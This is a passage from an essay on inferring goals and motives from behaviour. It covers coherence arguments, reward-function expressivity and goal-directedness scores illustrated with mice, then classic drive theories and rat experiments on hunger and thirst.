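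Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that every behaviour fits some utility function but thinks consistency still matters because of how the agent works internally. In one example, a software assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. The assistant may have valued that exact sequence above all others. But if its internal workings weigh money against gym access differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. More consistent rivals then have an advantage, and the assistant and its makers both have an incentive to remove the waste. Grace expects the result to be a more consistent version of what the assistant already wanted, rather than a new taste for odd sequences. Grace says it is unclear how strong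 this pressure is, since people have stayed inconsistent for a very long time.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Shah's construction that consistency has no effect on behaviour. It doesn't refute Shah's narrower point, because it relies on facts about the agent's internal workings that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Grace gives the example of two parked cars that behave identically for now, although the couple in one are happy to sit there and the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea.

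### Redescribing the options

Economists and philosophers encountered the same problem in how outcomes are described. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, considers a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take that apple if there were a second. Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y, and taking the second apple z. The guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, so no single ranking of the three options fits both choices.

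Politeness can explain this, as it could for the guest who avoided the largest apple. Taking the last apple is rude but taking one of two is not, so the two outcomes labelled y are different, and giving them separate labels removes the contradiction. Sen concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

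The trouble is that relabelling can remove any contradiction at all. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains are frightening, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing is dull, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. But we can split "home" into "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down the mountains", and Maurice then has a perfectly orderly ranking:

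home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountains refused)

If we may always describe an outcome as including the option the agent rejected, no set of preferences can violate transitivity. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality in this way and discusses Broome's warning that they can leave those requirements empty.

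Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might justify counting "home" as two outcomes, but the mere fact that Rome was the alternative would not. Transitivity then rules out some patterns of choice again, but the remedy needs a standard of reasonable preference that can't be derived from the choices themselves, which is close to what Sen said. It is also hard to apply to mice, since nobody has a theory of what it is reasonable for a mouse to prefer.

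An observer who wants to predict Maurice rather than judge him can set a different limit on redescribing his options. If a dislike of cowardice explains the third choice, Maurice should also choose sailing in rough weather over staying at home. The observer has to fix the new description before seeing that choice, because a description that is revised after every surprise can fit any behaviour, just as the trivial reward function does.

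### Behaviour that fits no objective of a given form

Once the observer commits to a form for the objective, some behaviour stops fitting. *A simple toy coherence theorem* allows values only for the state at some final time, with no rewards along the way and no chance events. For example, a mouse might be able to move between food, water and a nest at every step, but always stay where it is. If it starts at the water, it stays there when it could have ended at the food, so water must be at least as good as food. It also stays at the food when it starts there, so food must be at least as good as water. The same reasoning applies to the nest. The mouse's policy is therefore optimal only if all three final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

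The theorem generalises this. A policy fits only uniform values if and only if its inconsistent choices link all the final states, directly or through a chain. A mouse that finds walking tiring has a good reason to stay put, but the theorem excludes drawbacks along the way, such as tiredness. The observer learns that this mouse either doesn't care where it ends up or cares more about something along the way.

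A Markov reward, the usual kind of reward function, depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

A small case shows why. A mouse passes two junctions, one after the other, and the task is to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right are equally acceptable, and the two mixed routes are not. The state at the second junction does not record the first turn. Whatever rewards we attach to the four turns,

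total(left-left) + total(right-right) = total(left-right) + total(right-left)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the acceptable routes are each worth 10, the mixed routes average 10 as well, and at least one of them must be as good as the acceptable ones. No assignment of rewards can separate them.

The trivial reward doesn't contradict this, because it makes only one chosen policy optimal, such as left-left. It cannot make left-left and right-right both optimal while keeping the mixed routes worse. An observer who knows what else an agent would have accepted can therefore test more than one who knows only what it did. The impossibility also depends on how the observer defines the state. If the state at the second junction includes the first turn, a reward of 1 for repeating that turn makes both matching routes optimal and the mixed routes worse. Abel and colleagues also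 gave efficient algorithms that either find a Markov reward for a given task or show that none exists.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate show that a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same way as a combination of several rewards only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Many natural combinations are not weighted sums. Suppose a mouse chooses once between 10 units of food and 10 units of water, and its objective is to maximise the smaller of its two average intakes. Eating scores 0 because the mouse gets no water, and drinking scores 0 because it gets no food. Tossing a coin to decide gives an average of 5 units of each, so it scores 5. But under any single reward function, the expected reward for tossing the coin is the average of the rewards for eating and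 drinking, so it can't be higher than both.

An observer who saw only the coin-tossing could still fit a reward function to it by making food and water equally good. That function would wrongly imply that, for this mouse, always eating is as good as tossing the coin.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, instead of working from its physics or its design. Few people can work out a chess program's next move from its code, but a decent player can often guess it by asking which move would help to win.

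Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* applies this idea to Shah's twitching robot. A short program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movements that serve the robot's supposed objective would be much longer and no more accurate. On Fernandez's account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser, and it seems goal-directed to you if modelling it as a maximiser is your own best way of predicting it.

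Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This objection works against the second half of the account, which depends on how much the observer knows. It applies less to the first half, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on what its owner knows about electronics.

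*Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, rather than a device, which merely maps inputs to outputs. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally acts at random.

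The prior offsets the trivial objective's perfect fit. If a mouse faces 20 different situations with two possible actions in each, a model of pure chance gives its exact behaviour a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The trivial reward function gives that behaviour a probability of 1, but writing it down takes about 20 bits, one for each situation, so its prior probability is also about one in a million and it does no better than chance overall. "It wants cheese" takes the same few bits whether the mouse faces 20 situations or 2,000, and if it predicts most of the mouse's choices, it easily beats both.

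Describing a mouse as an agent with a goal may not be better than describing it as a device that responds to stimuli. "Turn towards the smell of cheese" is about as short as "it wants cheese", and on an open floor the two predict the same movements. Adding walls would help distinguish them. A mouse that first runs away from the smell to get round a barrier is easy to describe by its goal, while a list of responses that gets it through every maze soon becomes long.

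### A score for a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than the assumption of random choice does. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

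The calculation starts with a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An agent can have a goal without being good at achieving it, so the calculation then finds the most random policy for each level of success the mouse could have. In this example these are the Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β. The one that best predicts this mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, as the mouse does. Its odds of 4 to 1 must equal exp(2β), since the two outcomes differ by 2 in utility, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69.

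The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actions, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Doubling all the utilities would halve the best β without changing the score. As the example of the mouse that chose food 8 times in 10 showed, an observer can't separate β from the size of the utilities using the choices alone, but this score depends only on their product.

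The measure lets the researcher avoid the trivial fit by defining utility over outcomes and excluding the agent's own actions. When the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

The same formula gives these scores for other mice in the corridor, and for a second candidate goal, reaching a particular end:

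| Mouse | Goal about cheese | Goal about which end it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it, because cheese predicts its movements equally well, with a negative β. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and its score of 0 correctly reflects that this is luck. Its 0.69 in the last column is less informative, because a habit of turning left produces the same score as a strong preference for the left end of the corridor.

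MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the best policy's score also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they instead let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its path better than its actual goal.

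That result is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer an agent's objective by picking the goal with the highest score. The same problem arises when one goal is a means to another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for goals about the step as for goals about the outcome. A mouse that crosses a cage to the corner where the cheese always lies will score at least as high for reaching the corner as for getting the cheese.

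### In the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its technical cases, a mouse is in a corridor with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so every mouse there behaves optimally. The same is true of a stone, which cannot move, and of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

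When no action changes the utility, every Boltzmann policy chooses uniformly at random, whatever the value of β, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true but harmless if we read the score as an amount of evidence, since an experiment without cheese provides no evidence about whether the agent is pursuing it.

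Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to stop another mouse from eating it. In the corridor, these goals assign the same utilities to the same outcomes, so each scores 0.19. Offering other foods, or feeding the mouse first, would rule out some of them, but some more detailed goal will always fit the new results. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that a score measures how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it.

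One can accept nearly all of this and still defend the measure, because it is openly relative to a stated set of candidate goals. Speed is relative too, but two people who agree on a frame of reference will agree on how fast a train is moving. The measure is objective in the same sense, since anyone who computes the score for the 80 per cent mouse with respect to cheese will get 0.19, whatever they believe about the minds of mice. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the researcher left out the variable that matters.

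The comparison with speed is imperfect. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but we can't use a score for cheese to work out the score for a goal missing from the list, and no list is complete. Scores also depend on where the agent spends its time, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step takes them into different parts of the environment. The reply therefore supports a claim such as "cheese predicts this mouse's choices well in this corridor", but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that it doesn't support "this mouse is highly goal-directed" without qualification. They also accept that researchers can use the measures as practical tools if the assumptions are stated and the setting is suitable, so the two sides are closer than the title of their paper implies.

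Some settings are clearly unsuitable for inferring an objective at present. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Telling which requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such models quickly become too large to compute. Lack of ability is easier to handle. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) use separate tasks to estimate what a system can do, then measure how fully it uses those abilities to pursue a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that in language models this quantity is measurably distinct from performance and carries over between tasks.

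Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle which objective it has when its behaviour doesn't. This is partly because of an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, because very different weights can compute the same thing, and a classifier that sees only the weights has to learn which ones do. Richman and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons rather than their wiring, and did find signs of a mouse's next choice.

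## What part does a drive play in psychological explanations?

Psychologists explained animal behaviour with unobserved internal quantities long before anyone could record neurons while an animal made a choice. Hunger is the standard example. Several things make a rat hungry, and hunger affects how much it eats, how fast it runs towards food and how long it keeps pressing a lever. A theorist can link each cause to each behaviour separately, or connect them all through a single quantity, called an intervening variable. A drive is one such variable. In most theories, a drive explains an act only together with other causes.

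### Hull: drive times habit

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, set out the best-known theory of drive in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Its core is a product:

E = D × H

Here E is the strength of the animal's tendency to make a particular response, D is its drive, and H is habit strength, which measures how firmly it has learned to make that response in that situation. In a 1949 restatement, Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, has habit strength grow with the number of rewarded trials, N:

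H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

If a is 0.03, ten rewarded lever presses give a habit strength of about 0.5, and twenty give about 0.75. The animal responds only if E exceeds a threshold. When several incompatible responses exceed it, the animal makes whichever is strongest at that moment.

Because drive and habit multiply, neither produces behavior without the other. A starving rat that has never learned to press a lever has a habit strength of zero for pressing, so making it hungrier won't make it press. A well-trained rat that has just eaten its fill doesn't press either, although it still knows how. However, Hull assumed that animals are born with some responses that are more likely than random ones to end a need, so a hungry rat without a useful habit might still sniff around and find food.

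In Hull's theory, drive multiplies the strength of an animal's habits without changing which one is strongest. Suppose a rat has a habit strength of 0.6 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right. A drive of 2 gives tendencies of 1.2 and 0.6, and a drive of 4 gives 2.4 and 1.2. The rat turns left in both cases, though the higher drive widens the gap between the two tendencies. Hull even held that some drives partly activate habits learned under a different drive, so thirst might set off a response learned for food. Hunger and thirst can still lead to different choices because each produces its own internal sensations, and the rat can learn to turn left when it feels one and right when it feels the other.

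An observer who sees only the strength of a response can't separate drive from habit strength. A rat with a drive of 6 and a habit strength of 0.5 presses as vigorously as one with a drive of 4 and a habit strength of 0.75, since both products are 3. The Boltzmann rule likewise multiplies β by the difference in value, so an observer can't separate those two from choices alone. An experimenter can separate drive from habit by varying hunger and training independently, but this is difficult. Yamaguchi, whose doctoral work supplied much of Hull's account of drive, trained groups of rats at different levels of food deprivation. After he stopped rewarding them, the rats trained after 3 hours without food pressed the lever about 15 times on average, those trained after 24 hours about 24 times, and those trained after 72 hours about 40 times. Drive may not explain the whole difference, because each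 group had also learned to press at its own level of hunger, so the hungrier rats may have formed stronger habits.

A 1953 experiment by Cotton suggests a different role for hunger. Cotton trained rats to run down an alley at several levels of hunger and then timed them. Hungrier rats were faster, but hunger made little difference when Cotton left out the runs in which a rat stopped to sniff or do something else. Hull's theory can explain why hungrier rats get distracted less, because a higher drive widens the margin between running and sniffing. But it also predicts that they will run faster when nothing distracts them, and they barely did.

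The size of the reward matters as well. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, recounts that animals respond to increases and decreases in a reward in ways that depend on what they have come to expect, and that Hull added incentive to the theory. The 1949 formula has five factors:

E = D × V × K × J × H

V is the intensity of the stimulus that prompts the response, K grows with the amount of food, and J shrinks as the food takes longer to arrive. A hungry, well-trained rat may therefore rarely press a lever that delivers a crumb a minute later.

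*Kenneth Spence*, a profile from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes how Hull's student Spence used most of Hull's variables but arranged them differently. Spence added drive and incentive before multiplying by habit: E = (D + K) × H. A good enough reward can therefore move an animal that isn't hungry, whereas in Hull's version an animal with no drive does nothing, whatever the reward.

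Later findings support Spence on this point, though they also pose problems for both theories. A cue that an animal associates with a particular food can make the animal work for that food even when full. And hunger affects a learned action only if the animal has had a chance to learn the food's value when hungry. This suggests that hunger acts largely by changing the value of food, much as the mouse's utility function gave food a 3 when the mouse was hungry and a 1 when it was thirsty.

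### Several demands, one act

In Hull's theory, a drive explains behavior together with habit and incentive. Sigmund Freud also used several factors to explain a single act, but his were all motives. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), written with Josef Breuer, he argued that a neurotic symptom is usually overdetermined, meaning that several causes must combine to produce it. He later applied the idea to dreams. He once dreamed that he had written a monograph on a plant, and traced this image to a book on cyclamens in a shop window, his wife's love of cyclamens, his own early paper on the coca plant and a conversation with a colleague the evening before.

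Philosophers now mostly use "overdetermined" in a different sense, for an event with two or more causes, each sufficient by itself, as when two bullets hit a man at the same instant. The difference affects what an experiment can show, because removing one cause prevents an act that needs all of them but not an act for which any one would have been enough. Someone who ate cake from both hunger and a wish for comfort, when either would have been enough, will still eat it after a large lunch, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that hunger had played no part the first time.

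The psychoanalyst Robert Waelder turned overdetermination into a general law in *The Principle of Multiple Function* (1936). In Freud's later theory, the ego has to deal with instinctual drives, conscience and the outside world. Waelder added a fourth source of demands, the compulsion to repeat past experiences. The ego has to meet the demands of all four and also tries to master each one, which makes eight problems. Waelder held that every act is an attempt to solve all eight at once, though it solves some better than others. By offering to work late, for example, a man might satisfy a wish for admiration, ease his conscience, keep his job and repeat the way he once earned his father's approval.

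The word "every" is the problem, because an analyst who is certain beforehand that an act has eight functions will find eight. Similarly, an observer who may relabel Maurice's options at will can always find him an orderly ranking. It is much safer to say that many acts serve more than one demand, and then look for evidence in each case.

### Maslow's two claims

*A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943) is famous for its ranking of human needs. Physiological needs such as hunger come first, followed by safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. Each need emerges gradually as the ones before it are satisfied. The paper also makes two claims about the causes of behaviour.

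Most behaviour has several motives. People eat partly to fill their stomachs and partly for comfort, and someone who feels hungry may want comfort or dependence more than protein. People make love for sexual release, but also to feel powerful, to reassure themselves or to win affection. Maslow thought it possible in theory to find all five kinds of need in a single act. This fits the idea that most people have all their needs partly satisfied at once. Maslow imagined an average citizen whose physiological needs are 85 per cent satisfied, safety 70, love 50, esteem 40 and self-actualisation 10.

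Maslow was willing to speak of a pure hunger drive only when a man is starving, and thinks about food, dreams about food and wants nothing else. A rat that has gone 72 hours without food is in a similar state. Maslow objected to theories that treated such emergencies as typical, because an experimenter who starves an animal ensures that one motive will dominate.

Maslow also claimed that motives are only one class of causes of behaviour, alongside culture, biology and the immediate situation. When somebody hears the word "table" and pictures a table, an association produces the image and no need is involved. Some behaviour is expressive, meaning it reflects what a person is like without serving a purpose. Maslow's examples include a bass voice, a healthy man's springy walk and the smile of a happy man who is alone. An act can be both purposeful and expressive. A man may walk to the shop to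 buy bread, but the spring in his step isn't for anything. Maslow criticised Freud for treating "motivated" and "determined" as synonyms, since all behaviour has causes but not all of it has a motive.

Either claim could be true without the other. For example, hunger may be the only motive of a starving man eating rice with chopsticks, but his culture explains why he uses chopsticks.

The claim that behaviour has other causes is the more disruptive one for anyone trying to infer an objective. An observer who assumes that everything a man does promotes something he wants will wrongly conclude from his bass voice that he likes low notes. Maslow also warned against reading the ranking of needs directly from behaviour. His theory predicts which of two unmet needs a person will want to satisfy more, but the person may not act on that desire. Revealed preference theory does not allow for this difference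 between what people want and what they choose.

The evidence for the two claims is uneven. People clearly don't choose the natural pitch of their voices to achieve a goal, but it is much harder to see how one would show that someone ate a particular meal partly for comfort. Maslow relied mainly on clinical experience, complained about the lack of sound data and presented his theory as a framework for research.

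### One motive for everything

Some theories reduce all motives to one. Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. They may want food, money or a friend's recovery, but only as means.

The English clergyman Joseph Butler gave the classic argument against the view that people desire only pleasure in sermons published in 1726. Revenge is pleasant only to someone who wants an enemy to suffer, and a friend's recovery is pleasant only to someone who wants the friend to get well. In each case the pleasure comes from getting something the person already wanted, so the original desire must have been for the enemy's suffering or the friend's health rather than for pleasure.

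A hedonist can accept that the person wants the friend's recovery, and that this desire comes before the pleasure, without accepting that the person wants the recovery for its own sake. They may want it because they expect to feel happy, or because the friend's illness is distressing to watch. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this reply in the 1990s. It seems logically right to me, since Butler's premise is about whether the desire came before the pleasure, and the dispute is about whether the person wants the recovery as a means to feeling better. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of lilac, also need no earlier desire.

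 Psychologists have tried to settle that dispute with experiments on why people help others.

Hedonists sometimes reply, less convincingly, that people must have expected the most pleasure from whatever they did, or they would have done something else. "Pleasure" then just means whatever people choose, and the theory is as empty as a reward function that gives the mouse 1 for doing whatever it actually does.

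Alfred Adler, who broke with Freud in 1911, came to trace behaviour to a striving for superiority. He thought that children feel inferior because they are small and dependent, and that they spend their lives trying to overcome that feeling. One person compensates by outdoing everyone else, and another by developing an illness that excuses failure and keeps the family looking after them. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this could explain anything. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who risks his life to save the child needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Maslow kept the need for esteem, which Adler had stressed, but made it one of five basic needs.

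Theories that trace all behavior to a single motive still need other causes to explain it. Two hedonists with different beliefs about what is pleasant will behave differently, and Adler explained the different forms of striving for superiority partly by a child's position in the family. These theories contradict Maslow's claim that acts have several motives, but they are compatible with the claim that motives are only one class of causes.

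### Are high-level motives causes at all?

Psychologists now explain much behaviour by broad motives such as the need to belong, the achievement motive and the need for competence (to feel mastery and success). *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) argues that these motives are labels for regularities in behaviour and experience, and do not directly cause the behaviour.

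Their complaint is that such explanations leave the need itself a black box, because nobody has said what it consists of or how it produces the behaviour. The explanations aren't circular, since someone who attributes puzzle-solving to a need for competence can predict that the same person will also explore new places and seek feedback. But a need is hard to define when nobody has said what it consists of. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves marks in mathematics. They should hold self-esteem constant if it is a separate cause, but not if it is part of the need, and the theory doesn't settle which it is.

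Murayama and Jach illustrate their alternative with a model of curiosity. An agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding the missing information would be, and looks for it if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, which raises the value of similar information in future. New knowledge also reveals new gaps, so the process continues. The agent behaves as if it needed competence, although no part of the model represents such a need. The value of information explains why the agent explores and the loop explains why its interest lasts, whereas the label "need for competence" combines the two.

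In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino defends high-level motives as causes. On a common account of causation, A causes B if changing A is a way to change B. Changing people's need for competence changes how much they explore, so the need counts as a cause. Scarantino adds that if a lower-level explanation stopped a motive from being a cause, then computations would not be causes either, since neurons explain them, and nor would neurons, since particles explain them. Scarantino does have doubts about the need for competence, but for a different reason. It covers both a student exploring possible degree subjects and a rat exploring a maze, which may have little in common.

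Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan object that the model assumes what it was meant to replace, since a person who doesn't want to know something won't care about a gap in their knowledge. They also cite practical successes, such as students becoming more engaged and doing better when their teachers learn to support their autonomy. Brendan Schuetze and Luke Rutten agree that high-level motives aren't literal causes, but think the model replaces one black box with another, because it doesn't explain why information is rewarding. They would judge theories by their usefulness, and teachers have found simple ideas about motives easier to use than computational models. Michael Richter and Guido Gendolla reply that psychologists have been investigating the mechanisms behind motivation for decades, and cite Hull's theory as an early example.

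In their response, Murayama and Jach deny that they want to abolish high-level motives. They accept a comparison with the equator or the average person, which are useful in explanations but don't cause anything. They concede that their own model is underspecified, but say the same of most older theories. For instance, the claim that people do more of what they value doesn't explain how they come to value it. The classroom studies show that changing teachers' behaviour affects students, but they don't show that the effect runs through a need for autonomy. That need is too loosely defined for anyone to know whether the programme changed it alone.

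This last point answers the appeal to interventions well. The response is less convincing on Scarantino's regress, because it treats computational processes as the direct causes without explaining why neurons aren't the direct causes instead. A functionalist, for whom a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role, could say that the whole curiosity loop is the need for competence and that it causes exploration. The disagreement would then be partly about words, but whether the label refers to one thing or several still matters for prediction. If the need were a single quantity, anything that raised it should increase both exploration and lasting interest. But in Murayama and Jach's model, a prize for one answer could set off a search that ends as soon as the person finds it.

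### What finding a drive leaves open

A drive that contributes to an act need not be its only cause. Suppose an experimenter shows that hunger contributes to a rat's lever-pressing, because the rat presses less after a meal. If Hull was right that response tendency is drive multiplied by habit strength, the question of how much of the pressing is due to hunger has no answer. A rat with a drive of 4 and a habit strength of 0.75 has a response tendency of 3. If either the drive or the habit were zero, the tendency would be zero, so all of it could be attributed to either one. The experimenter can say only how much a given change in hunger would change the tendency, and that amount depends on the habit. One more unit of drive adds 0.75 to this rat's tendency, but 0.5 to that of a less trained rat with a habit strength of 0.5.

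A person's choice usually has several possible causes. If a woman who skipped breakfast takes a biscuit at a meeting, and would have been less likely to take it after a full breakfast, hunger was one of the causes. She may also have been bored, the plate may have been within reach, and everyone else may have taken one. An observer who records her objective only as "getting food" will be surprised when she takes another biscuit at a meeting straight after lunch.

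## How can experiments tell one motive from another, or one from several?

Saying that a rat drank because it was thirsty explains nothing if the drinking is our only evidence of the thirst. Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), illustrates this circularity with three rats that run down the same alley at different speeds. An experimenter can credit the fastest rat with the most of some "factor X", but X can't explain the speeds if they are the only evidence of it. The experimenter needs independent evidence, such as how long ago each rat last ate or how active it is in a different cage. Even an exact, independent measure is useless if it doesn't predict behavior. Brown gives the example of defining the strength of a man's drive as the length of his nose, which anyone could measure with a ruler.

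### Nine links or six

In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to show what a good intervening variable adds. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. Thirst affects how much water the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine it takes to make the rat refuse the water. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three behaviours takes nine links. If every cause acts through a single state of thirst, six are enough, three into the state and three out of it. With ten causes and ten behaviours, there would be 100 direct links, or 20 through thirst.

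Fewer links make a theory simpler, but they don't make it true. The better reason to take the single state seriously is that it makes a prediction that nine separate links do not. If T is the rat's level of thirst, then

water drunk = f(T), lever pressing = g(T), quinine tolerated = h(T)

where none of the three ever falls as T rises. Suppose 20 hours without water and a certain dose of salt both lead rats to drink 12 millilitres. If drinking rises steadily with thirst over this range, both treatments have produced the same T, so both groups should also press equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. Nine separate links would allow any combination of results.

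The three measures can change at different rates even when a single state drives them all. A rat's stomach holds only so much, so drinking may level off while lever pressing is still increasing. Miller found this pattern with hunger. As a fast went on, the amount that rats ate levelled off, but they kept working harder for food and accepting more quinine in it. However, a single state can't produce a reversal, in which one of two treatments has the larger effect on one measure and the smaller effect on another.

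In 1957, Miller and two colleagues let some thirsty rats drink a fixed amount of water and put the same amount directly into the stomachs of others. Both treatments reduced how much the rats then drank and how fast they pressed a lever for water, but drinking reduced both more. The two measures therefore ranked the treatments in the same order, as they should if both depend on a single state. But measures of thirst disagreed often enough that Hsiao and Rasmussen published a paper in 1968 that looked for an explanation in how rats react to something unpleasant in the liquid. The quinine test has a weakness of this kind, because a treatment that dulled a rat's sense of taste would make the rat look thirstier.

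The clearest reversal came from experiments on hunger. Miller and his colleagues damaged a small part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in rats. *Neuroscience*, a page on a website about Miller's work, reports that such a rat overate until it was grossly obese but showed none of the other signs of hunger. The damaged rats did less work for food than normal rats did, and quinine put them off sooner. They therefore seemed hungrier than normal rats by how much they ate but less hungry by how hard they worked. One plausible explanation is that the damage weakened whatever ends a meal without strengthening whatever makes a rat seek one. In that case, the amount eaten depends on at least two quantities. Miller concluded that researchers should always use several measures.

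### Treatments that change two states at once

The test also assumes that the experimenter can change thirst without changing anything else that matters. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and Drinking as a Function of Maintenance Schedule*, showed that this is hard. They kept 12 rats for 21 hours at a time with food, water, both or neither. Rats without food drank only 41 per cent of their usual water, and rats without water ate only 57 per cent of their usual food. Taking away a rat's water therefore also leaves it short of food.

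The rats' apparent hunger then depended on what the experimenters offered them:

| Available in the previous 21 hours | Food eaten when offered food alone | Food eaten when offered food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 2.5 g | 3.6 g |
| Food only | 1.1 g | 5.6 g |
| Water only | 7.0 g | 8.7 g |

The water-deprived rats ate less than half as much as the undeprived rats when only dry food was available, but about one and a half times as much when there was also water. Thirst was stopping them from eating in the first test, but an observer who saw only that test would conclude that they weren't very hungry.

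Dry food, one of Miller's three causes of thirst, has a similar problem. In another experiment, Verplanck and Hayes used 48 rats that had gone nearly 21 hours without food. They then gave some of the rats dry food but no water for an hour. When these rats next got water, they drank 10.5 grams in an hour, while rats that had received nothing in the meantime drank 1.3 grams. The dry food had made the rats thirsty, but it had also made them less hungry. If the two groups then pressed a lever at different rates, the experimenter couldn't attribute the whole difference to thirst.

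### Do the measures go together?

Another test compares animals that have had the same treatment. In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a procedure for testing a model with an intervening variable against one without it. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses how Sober would use it to find out whether chimpanzees understand what others see. If one inner state underlies success on two tasks, the animals that succeed on one should be more likely than the rest to succeed on the other.

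The same reasoning applies to thirst in a group of rats that have all gone 20 hours without water. If deprivation affects drinking and lever pressing through separate links, the rats that drink the most should be no more likely than the others to press the fastest. If it affects both through one state that is stronger in some rats than in others, the rats that drink the most should also press the fastest. But a lively rat may do more of everything, so the experimenter should also measure something unrelated to water, such as running in a wheel, and check that drinking and pressing correlate more strongly with each other than either does with running.

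*The Structure of Motivational Manifestations as Measured in the Laboratory Rat* (1974) reports tests of 134 rats in three mazes, with fear, thirst and the desire for company as the motives. The researchers took 29 to 36 measurements in each maze and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of measurements that vary together. The analysis produced 13 factors in each maze, eight of which recurred in all three. The researchers interpreted four of these eight as abilities and four as aspects of motivation. This result counts against treating thirst as a single quantity, but it isn't decisive, because the correlations can't show whether a factor is a motive or just a general tendency to move about.

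### Hinde's criticism of unitary drives

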